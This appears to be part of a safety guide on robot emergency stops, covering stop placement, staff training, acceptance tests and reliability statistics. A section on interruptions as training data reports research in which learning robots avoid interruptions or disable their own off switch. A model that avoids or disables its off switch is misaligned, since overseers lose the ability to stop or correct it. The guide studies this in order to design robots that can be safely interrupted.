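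Handing control back to the robot can also go wrong. The person may still be leaning into the cart, or the errand may no longer make sense. When the driver set the parking brake and got out, the forklift waited at least five seconds and then needed an explicit command from the supervisor to resume. Before it moved, it rang a bell, flashed red lights and counted down on its signs. A robot with a learned policy should also discard any movements it computed before the takeover, because they start from a position it is no longer in.

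### When interruptions become training data

Developers often use records of a robot's work to train it further. If those records include interruptions, the robot may learn to avoid the places or people that led to them, even though nobody wanted it to.

The problem is best understood for reinforcement learning, in which a robot tries different actions and learns which ones earn the most reward. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down outside and carries it in, so it earns nothing. The robot may learn to stay indoors, even though carrying boxes in is more important.

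A robot is called safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) says more simply that the robot should neither seek nor avoid interruptions.

#### A worked example

In a simplified version of the warehouse, the robot can sort a box for a reward of 0.6 or go outside for 0. Once outside, it can carry a box in for 1 or return empty-handed for 0. An interruption forces it to return empty-handed.

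To judge the step outside, the learning method adds the reward for that step to the value of what comes next. Three methods use different values for "what comes next":

| Method | What it assumes will come next | Value of going outside | What the robot learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarsa | What actually happened, including interruptions | 0 + (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 0.5 | Stay inside |
| Q-learning | The best action available | 0 + 1 = 1 | Go outside |
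| Safe Sarsa | The action the robot would have chosen itself | 0 + 1 = 1 | Go outside |

A robot that learns with Sarsa stays inside once people interrupt more than 40% of its trips, because the value it calculates for going outside then drops below 0.6. Q-learning and Safe Sarsa leave the interruptions out of that calculation.

This works only if the record shows the interruption as an action somebody imposed. If it shows only that carrying boxes earned nothing half the time, Q-learning also learns a value of 0.5.

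#### What the proof assumes

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa are safely interruptible when the robot faces a finite number of situations, can get from any one to any other, and keeps trying every action in each. The reward must also describe the task correctly.

The proof lets the robot ignore some interruptions during training, with a probability that shrinks towards zero. If people stopped the robot every time it reached a certain place, it could never learn what to do there. This is the hardest condition for a real robot to meet, because an emergency stop must work every time. The guarantee therefore does not cover places where people always press the button.

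In *Enter the Matrix*, Riedl and Harrison (2017) object that developers would have to find the right rate of shrinkage by trial and error. They propose switching an interrupted robot's software to a simulation, where it keeps earning rewards while a person moves the real machine. The simulation would have to be realistic enough that the software doesn't learn that interruptions make its task easier or harder.

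An easier remedy is for a site to use a robot that does not learn during its shifts, so that the developer can check each retrained version before installing it. In their simple simulated world, a robot that had finished learning before anyone pressed the button did not try to disable it. Its total reward fell from 9,967 to 5,655, but it could no longer change its behaviour in response.

#### Which methods ignore interruptions

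Whether a learning method ignores interruptions depends on which future actions it uses in its calculation. Researchers once thought it depended on whether the method learns about the behaviour the robot is actually following, as Sarsa does, or about the best possible behaviour, as Q-learning does. Langlois and Everitt (2021) show in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that this is wrong, because Safe Sarsa, which they call Virtual Sarsa, learns about the robot's own behaviour and still ignores interruptions.

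Researchers tested four methods in two small simulated worlds. In one, the robot could disable its off switch. In the other, it could drink whisky for a small reward, but its movements then became unreliable.

| Method | Disabled the off switch | Drank the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy, which tries whole behaviours and keeps the most rewarding | Yes | No |

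The methods that did not tamper with the off switch also failed to avoid the whisky, because they ignored anything that changed their chosen actions. On a real robot, the equivalent of the whisky might be a kerb that damages its steering. Developers who choose Q-learning to make a robot easy to interrupt therefore need another way to teach it to avoid damage, such as a penalty in the reward.

Policy-gradient methods, which developers often use to teach legged robots to walk, adjust the robot's behaviour directly towards higher reward. *AI Safety Gridworlds* classes them as not safely interruptible, though a simple modification can sometimes fix this. If one server learns for a whole fleet of carts, interrupting them can also change the joint behaviour it learns, according to *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017).

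#### Robots that learn by imitation

Many vision-language-action models learn mainly by imitating movements from recorded demonstrations. The CIRRA robot, for example, learned each of its eight skills from 50 demonstrations. Pure imitation involves no reward, so it gives the robot no incentive to keep people away from its stop button, and the proofs about Q-learning and Sarsa do not apply. If developers later improve the network by reinforcement learning, the incentive problem returns.

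Imitation can still teach a robot to avoid places where people interrupt it, depending on which recordings the developer keeps. Suppose a developer has recorded 100 deliveries through a north corridor and 100 through a south corridor. Workers interrupted half of the northern deliveries because that corridor passes the canteen. If the developer deletes the interrupted runs, 50 northern and 100 southern runs remain. A network that copies these proportions takes the north corridor a third of the time instead of half.

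If the developer then retrains the cart on recordings of its own deliveries, again deleting the interrupted ones, the share falls to one in five, and after another round to one in nine. The cart now rarely uses a good corridor, although it never had a reason to avoid anyone. Orseau and Armstrong also warn that removing interrupted records is likely to bias what a robot learns.

Keeping the interrupted runs may instead teach the robot to halt near the canteen by itself, because the recordings show it halting there but the network may have no information about the button press. It is better to mark when a person intervened, leave the imposed halt out of the training data, and count each remaining northern run twice to restore the balance.

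Some interruptions show that the robot needs more training. If people keep stopping the cart in front of ladders, the developer should add demonstrations of it driving round them. Workers' notes on why they intervened also help, because a stop for a ladder and a stop for a lunch queue look the same in a record of wheel speeds.

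## Placing the controls, training people and testing the result

In March 2026, a video circulated of a humanoid robot dancing in a hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California. The robot hit a table with its hands and sent chopsticks and sauce flying. One employee tried to pull it away and two more had to help, according to KTVU's *Dancing robot won't stop routine at Cupertino hot pot restaurant*. It kept marching on the spot while they held it, then froze mid-move.

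Accounts of the cause differ. An employee told The Mercury News that somebody had accidentally started a more vigorous dance (Ngo, 2026, *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware at Haidilao hot pot*). She said the only damage was a few spilled sauces. The restaurant's owner, the Chinese chain Haidilao, said the robot was too close to a table because a guest had asked for it to come nearer (Fox Business, *Restaurant robot goes haywire, sends tableware flying before breaking out in dance*). Haidilao also said the robot was performing preprogrammed movements and "was not malfunctioning or out of control" (eWeek, 2026, *Dancing Robot Goes Haywire at California Restaurant, Sends Plates and Food Flying*).

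Both accounts could be true. The wrong dance would explain why the robot moved so violently, and the robot's position would explain why it hit the table. The software may have worked as programmed. But none of this explains why three employees could not stop the robot immediately.

### What the video shows about the stop

The video shows an employee holding the robot with one hand and using a phone with the other. In *Robot Goes Berserk in California Restaurant, Dragged Away by Staff After Smashing*, Tangermann writes that the employee was "presumably" looking for the controls in an app. SFist's *Viral Video of Dancing Robot Going Nuts In Restaurant Was From Cupertino* (2026) presents this as fact. KTVU reports that staff eventually deactivated the robot, but it is not clear how.

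Many viewers concluded that the robot had no emergency stop button, while NBC's technology analyst, Joanna Stern, concluded that it must have had a kill switch the staff couldn't use. Both conclusions are guesses. According to The American Bazaar, TechCrunch thought the robot looked like an X2 from the Chinese company AgiBot, but nobody appears to have confirmed the model.

If the robot was an X2, its stop button was on a handheld remote control. According to AgiBot's user guide, pressing the button makes every joint go limp and the robot collapses. The X2 weighs about 35 kilograms and stands 1.31 metres tall. Pressing the button would have dropped it among three employees, next to a table in a restaurant where guests cook their food in hot broth.

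One viewer asked why there was no big red button on the robot's back. Anyone pressing such a button on an X2 would be standing where the robot could fall on them. AgiBot recommends keeping everyone at least 1 metre away, which is less than the robot's height, and forbids intervening by hand while it is running. Staff who follow this guidance can stop the robot only if somebody has the remote or another working control within reach.

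### Where to put the controls

The restaurant staff needed a working control within reach that stopped this particular robot, and they needed to know how to use it. A buyer can check each of these conditions by walking the floor before the robot arrives.

#### Reach

A button on the cart's body helps people beside the cart more than people in front of it. At 1.2 metres per second, the cart on the building floor travels 0.6 metres after someone presses the button. If the plumber presses a button on the front at arm's length, about 0.7 metres, the cart stops 10 centimetres from him. On a wet floor it needs 1.1 metres to stop, so it hits him. The cart therefore needs a button on each side, low enough for someone kneeling or lying on the floor to reach, and people who work in its path need a radio stop.

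Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* shows the emergency stop button on the rear of the RBQ, a legged robot. Someone facing the robot has to walk round it to reach the button, but the robot also comes with a remote stop. A humanoid that falls when it stops should have its button on a post outside the fall zone, and an attendant should wear a second one on their belt.

Wall buttons are easy to find but often too far away. If they are 10 metres apart, a worker by the wall may have to walk 5 metres, which takes about three seconds. The cart travels another 3.8 metres in that time, so the worker has to notice the danger when the cart is more than 5.5 metres from the ladder.

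A phone is worse. If it takes eight seconds to unlock the phone, open the app, connect to the robot and find the command, the cart travels almost 10 metres.

#### A control that looks live but is dead

A remote with a flat battery looks the same as one that works. AgiBot warns that an X2 remote with low charge may fail to switch the robot's mode and may cause the robot to fall. A tablet can also keep showing a bright red stop button after it has lost its connection.

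A better remote has a lamp that lights only while it is receiving replies from the robot. If the bulb fails, a working remote looks dead, which is the safer mistake because people will reach for another control. The tablet should grey out its button when the connection drops. When a remote is out of service, somebody should lock it away rather than leave it on the charging rack.

Checking the stop before each shift finds many of these faults. AgiBot tells users of its G2 robot to make sure the emergency stop button works before they use the robot. Rainbow Robotics' *E‑Stop Basics* tells users to check, before driving the robot, that the stop halts it, and to keep the stop within reach during all first tests.

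#### Stopping the right robot

Large numbers on the carts and their remotes help only people who take the time to read them. Having a cart flash its lights whenever somebody picks up its remote would also help, because the worker would see which cart the remote controls before needing to stop it.

A wall button needs a sign showing what it stops, such as "All carts in this corridor". Without the sign, people may not think to check where the other carts have stopped.

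#### Visitors

Visitors have no app, remote or training. In a restaurant, they may be the people closest to the robot. They can use a red button on a post if it is in plain sight and labeled "Stop robot".

Some visitors will press the stop button for fun. A locked cover would prevent that, but it would also prevent a frightened person from using the button. If pressing the button makes the robot collapse, the site should choose a robot that sits down when it stops, or keep the public further from the robot, instead of making the button harder to use.

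In June 2026, a video went viral of a humanoid robot kicking a small child in the stomach at an event in China, as Zwiezen (2026) reports in *Robot Kicks Small Child In Stomach During Event*. A sudden kick is over before a bystander can press a stop button, so the protection has to come from distance or a barrier.

### How much attention watching takes

Assigning someone to press the stop button may make up for poor placement. *Somatic Safety* (Benford, Caleb-Solly and colleagues, 2025) describes what that job was like when professional dancers improvised with two robot arms. One dancer moved the first arm by hand while the second arm copied its movements beside another dancer. Each arm had an operator whose only job was to watch and press its emergency stop if necessary.

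In one exercise, a dancer crouched under the moving arm, which brushed the dancer's back. The operator held her hand over the stop button but did not press it. She said afterwards that she had been uncomfortable but trusted the dancer's skill. The dancer had felt where the arm was going and enjoyed the exercise, so a stop was probably unnecessary. But the operator had to judge from the outside whether the dancer was taking the risk deliberately.

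Another time, the team played a recorded movement on the wrong arm by mistake. A dancer was leaning back on cushions close by and was not ready to move.

| Time on the video | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The operator watches the arm with her hand over the button |
| 12 seconds | She shifts her gaze to follow the end of the arm as it sinks; the person running the software looks up |
| 20 seconds | The dancer draws in both arms and glances at the operator; the person running the software makes a concerned noise and stands up |
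| 27 seconds | The arm changes direction and moves quickly towards the dancer's legs |
| 29 seconds | The end of the arm comes close to the dancer's thigh, and the operator presses the button |

The researchers describe awareness growing over ten seconds, during which nobody spoke. The operator was watching closely, had her hand in place and had no other task, yet she pressed only when the arm was almost touching the dancer. A cart at full speed travels 12 metres in that time.

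Benford and colleagues chose these episodes to illustrate themes in their recordings, so the episodes cannot show how often operators hesitate. Dancers also seek out contact that most workers would avoid. Still, the setting was easier for the operators than a building site, because they knew the robots, stood close to them and expected trouble.

#### Why a busy worker cannot do it

Suppose the cart is 6 metres from the ladder when it becomes clear that the two will collide. If the plumber has a button within reach, he has to notice before the cart is 1.8 metres away, which gives him 3.5 seconds. If he looks up once every 30 seconds, the chance that he looks up during that time is 3.5/30, or about 12%. He would have to look up every 3.5 seconds to be sure of noticing in time, and that would leave him little time to work.

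Some customers in the one-button study missed the robot's mistakes even though they were watching it closely. A site that relies on someone to watch a robot therefore has to pay that person to do only that.

San Mateo County in California now has less demanding requirements. In August 2026, its supervisors approved a resolution calling for permits and an emergency kill switch for commercial humanoid robots, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Mateo County one of 1st places in US to pass resolution* (2026). The ordinance that followed, effective 29 October 2026, covers mobile robots in businesses that serve the public in the county's unincorporated areas, according to The National Law Review's *The Future Is Here! If You Want to Deploy a Commercial Robot*. Applicants must submit a plan for emergency manual shutdown and logs of incidents and malfunctions. A trained supervisor must be on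 the premises whenever the robot is working in a public area.

By that summary, a supervisor in the kitchen would satisfy the rule about being on the premises. A restaurant that wants the supervisor to be able to stop the robot should also require them to stay within sight of it and carry the remote.

### Who feels allowed to press

When the operator in the dance workshop stopped the arm, she said "sorry". She later said she had worried about shutting down a robot while a dancer was having a great time. The team then discussed whether a robot expert or a dance expert should hold the button.

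On a building site, the plumber knows the ladder and the storekeeper knows the cart, but either may be the only person watching when the cart needs to stop. So everyone needs permission to press the stop button, including agency workers on their first morning. Written permission may not be enough if the first person to stop the cart unnecessarily is told off. A supervisor who thanks that person and restarts the cart encourages others to press the button more than a poster would.

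A site's log of button presses and near misses should also record which group of workers made each press. If agency workers put in half the hours near the carts but make only a tenth of the presses, they may not feel allowed to use the button, or they may work on quieter floors. Somebody should ask them.

#### Needless stops

The log should include automatic stops too. The robot arms in the dance workshops locked suddenly whenever a dancer moved them past one of the manufacturer's limits, such as the limit on speed. This frustrated the dancers, who tried wiggling them to find the limit and eventually learned to move more slowly. Workers with a deadline might look for a way around the limit instead.

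Benford and colleagues suggest that robots resist or give some other cue before they freeze. A cart could slow and beep when something approaches its stop zone, so a worker can step aside before the cart halts. This would reduce needless stops without shrinking the zone.

### Training

The operator who stopped the arm thought for a moment that she hadn't pressed the button properly. Benford and colleagues take this as a reason to practise beforehand. Everyone who works near the cart should therefore press its real button while it is moving, feel the button latch and watch how far the cart travels before it stops. They should also practise with the radio stop, because it may feel different.

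The same session can cover the inspection, reset and restart. For the RBQ, Rainbow Robotics also tells users to get people and animals at least 2 metres away first, and to put the robot back in its starting pose if it has fallen or shifted.

People also get used to robots quickly. In *Perceived safety during human-robot interaction with an autonomous mobile robot*, Haney, Ammons and Choi had 56 people load boxes onto a simulated cart in a virtual warehouse. Each person did 18 trials with different speeds, heights and paths. As the trials went on, participants reported less surprise and mental effort and more trust in the robot, but their fear did not change significantly.

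People probably act more calmly when they are less surprised. But more trust may make them watch less closely, and the study did not test how they would respond to a robot that was about to hit something. Training should therefore include a cart that does something wrong, such as driving at a foam ladder.

Participants were most surprised when the cart followed a curved path around shelving at 1.5 metres per second. They rated their surprise at 1.7 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 1.3 on a straight path at the same speed. The difference is small, and most participants were young adults in a simulation, but the result suggests practising at corners as well as in open aisles.

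### Six tests, in order

The tests below start with the machine alone and end with people who don't know that a test is under way. A site should fix whatever fails before moving on, because the later tests rely on a stop that works.

| Test | What to record | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stopping distance with a full load on the worst floor | Speed, load, floor, distance from press to standstill | Any run longer than the floor plan allows for; a load that shifts |
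| 2. Radio loss | Time and distance from lost signal to standstill; needless stops per shift | A cart that drives on after the time limit, or moves by itself when the signal returns |
| 3. Reset without restart | Every movement between the press and the restart command | Any movement of the wheels or an arm |
| 4. Recall in each task state | Where the cart, the box, the errand and the stock record end up | A cart that leaves during a handover; a record that does not match the shelf |
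| 5. False or expired route instruction | Who could enter it, which carts used it, what they did when it was wrong | An unauthorised opening; a cart that enters after expiry or gets stranded |
| 6. Unannounced drill with new staff | Time to press, first control tried, robot stopped | A press that comes too late, or on the wrong control |

#### 1. Stopping distance

Testers run the cart at full speed on the wettest, steepest and smoothest floors it will use. They try the heaviest load and the tallest, since a tall load may topple before a heavy one does. A phone filming at 60 frames a second can capture both the button press and the wheels, and the cart moves only 2 centimetres between frames.

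Ten runs under each condition are a reasonable start. The site should plan for the longest stopping distance rather than the average, because someone may be in front of the cart on its worst run. One run should be first thing on a Monday, after the brakes have been in the damp all weekend.

Rainbow Robotics tells users to assume a stopping distance of up to about 1 metre on flat ground and possibly more on slopes or uneven floors. This estimate is useful for keeping people back during the first run, but it doesn't replace measuring the robot's actual stopping distance.

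#### 2. Radio loss

Testers try removing the remote's battery, carrying the remote out of range, and driving the cart behind steel shelving and into the lift. With a watchdog set to 0.5 seconds, the cart should stop on a dry floor within about 1.2 metres of where it lost the signal. Testers then restore the signal while holding the joystick forward, and the cart must stay still.

The fleet's wireless network needs a separate test. When testers switch off an access point, recalls can no longer reach the cart, so it should stop at the end of the route it has already received. The radio stop and the button on the cart's body must still work.

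The site can count needless stops in the same working week that it records the radio gaps. The buyer and supplier should agree beforehand on how many are acceptable, to avoid a dispute afterwards.

#### 3. Reset without restart

Testers press the button in the middle of an errand, then send the cart a recall, a new errand and a resume command. They then release the button and wait several minutes. The cart should stand still until somebody gives a separate restart command, then ask which errand to follow.

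The test should also cover two people each pressing a stop button. If one button is released while the other is still down, a restart command must have no effect. Testers should repeat this after turning the cart off and on again, in case its software loses the record of the stop.

#### 4. Recall in each task state

Testing a recall takes 12 runs, because it can arrive on time, late or twice in each of the four task states, from loading to after the handover. Someone has to check the shelf and the stock record after every run.

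Twelve runs do not cover every sequence of actions people might take. In *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Automation Systems*, Huck, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022) describe software that systematically searches for dangerous sequences. They modelled a worker who fetches parts for a robot and starts and stops it from a panel. A laser scanner stops the robot when the worker comes close, unless the worker has chosen a mode that overrides the scanner.

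Within a limit of ten events, the software found 22 sequences of human actions that could put the worker next to a running robot. In one, the worker starts the robot in override mode, fetches a part and sets it down in front of the moving arm. The combination is dangerous even though each step is ordinary. The model does not include how long each step takes, so some sequences may be harmless in practice. The researchers therefore check them in a more detailed simulation.

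A site without such software can write each command and each human action on a card, shuffle the cards and consider whether events in that order could hurt someone. Staff can then run any worrying sequence as an extra test, with a foam dummy in place of the person.

#### 5. False and expired route instructions

Testers add a passage to the map that ends at a wall of cardboard boxes. The cart should stop, report the blockage and take another route, and the supervisor should be able to see who added the passage. The testers also try to open a passage with a visitor's login, which the software must refuse.

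To test expiry, testers set an opening to lapse just before a cart reaches it, and the cart should stay out. They then repeat the test with the opening lapsing while a cart is halfway through, and that cart should finish crossing. Testers should not use a real drop, because the scanner may not detect the edge. They can mark the hole with tape on the floor, and a tester with a radio stop walks beside the cart.

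#### 6. The unannounced drill

All staff should know that drills happen, but not when. An organiser puts a foam ladder in the cart's path, makes it as hard for the scanner to detect as the real ladder, and keeps people out of the way. An observer holds a second stop control. If the danger becomes visible when the cart is 6 metres from the ladder, a new worker has 4.5 seconds to press the button.

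The observer notes which control the worker reaches for first and afterwards asks what they thought each control would do. If a worker taps "recall" or runs for help, the placement, labels or training is at fault, and the site should fix that instead of blaming the worker. The drill should also include the night shift and someone who has never seen the cart, provided they agree to take part in a safety exercise.

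The site should repeat test 1 after fitting new brakes or tyres, test 2 after changing the radio network, and tests 3 to 5 after a software update. It should repeat the drill whenever many new people have started.

### What 300 clean presses show

Suppose the emergency stop works 300 times in a row. If each press fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n clean presses is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure probability that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set this chance to 5%:

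(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a stop works on all 300 test presses, testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure probability is below 1%, but not that it is close to zero. A stop that failed 1% of the time would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of working all 300 times.

| Clean presses | Failure probability is below about | Testing time at 2 minutes a press |
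|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1 hour |
| 300 | 1% | 10 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 hours |

One failure in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%. Testers should not dismiss the failure and keep counting. Once an engineer has repaired the fault, the count starts again, because the earlier presses did not test the repaired machine.

The formula is also valid only if the test presses resemble those in real use. Three hundred presses on a dry afternoon are weak evidence of how the control will work on a cold morning, with a worn button or on the other carts in the fleet. Pre-shift checks add variety with little extra work. Checking twelve carts on 250 days a year gives 3,000 presses, although most of these test a cart that is standing still or moving slowly.

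#### Why the circuit has to carry the claim

Testing is a poor way to confirm the reliability of a stop that rarely fails, such as the one on the robot arm whose maker lists one dangerous failure in 35 million hours. If its button is pressed only once a year, a fault goes unnoticed for six months on average. The chance that the stop doesn't work at a random moment is then 4,380 hours divided by 35 million, or about one in 8,000. Testers would need about 24,000 presses without a failure to confirm that, which would take 100 eight-hour shifts at two minutes a press. Pressing the button every day would cut the chance to about one in 3 million, provided each press reveals any fault.

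Engineers can show that a two-channel stop button is reliable with fewer presses if they test each channel separately. Suppose testers press each channel 300 times and show that each fails less than 1% of the time. If the channels fail independently, both will fail together less than once in 10,000 presses. Showing this by testing the whole button would take 30,000 presses without a failure.

The two channels don't always fail independently, because water in the button or a crushed cable can disable both at once. If 5% of each channel's failures have a shared cause like this, the stop fails in up to about 0.06% of presses, six times as often as it would if all failures were independent. Engineers therefore run the two cables separately and seal the button.

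Testers can check this design by disconnecting one channel. The cart must stop, and it must not restart until somebody reconnects the wire. Testers learn more about the circuit from this check, which takes a few minutes, than from another hundred successful presses of the stop button.

Calculations of a stop circuit's reliability don't include the worker who has to press the stop. If one worker in ten hesitates too long, the stop comes too late in 10% of emergencies, however good the wiring is. Drills are the way to measure this, but the measurement is coarse. If ten new workers all press the stop in time, that shows only that fewer than about 26% of such workers would fail.
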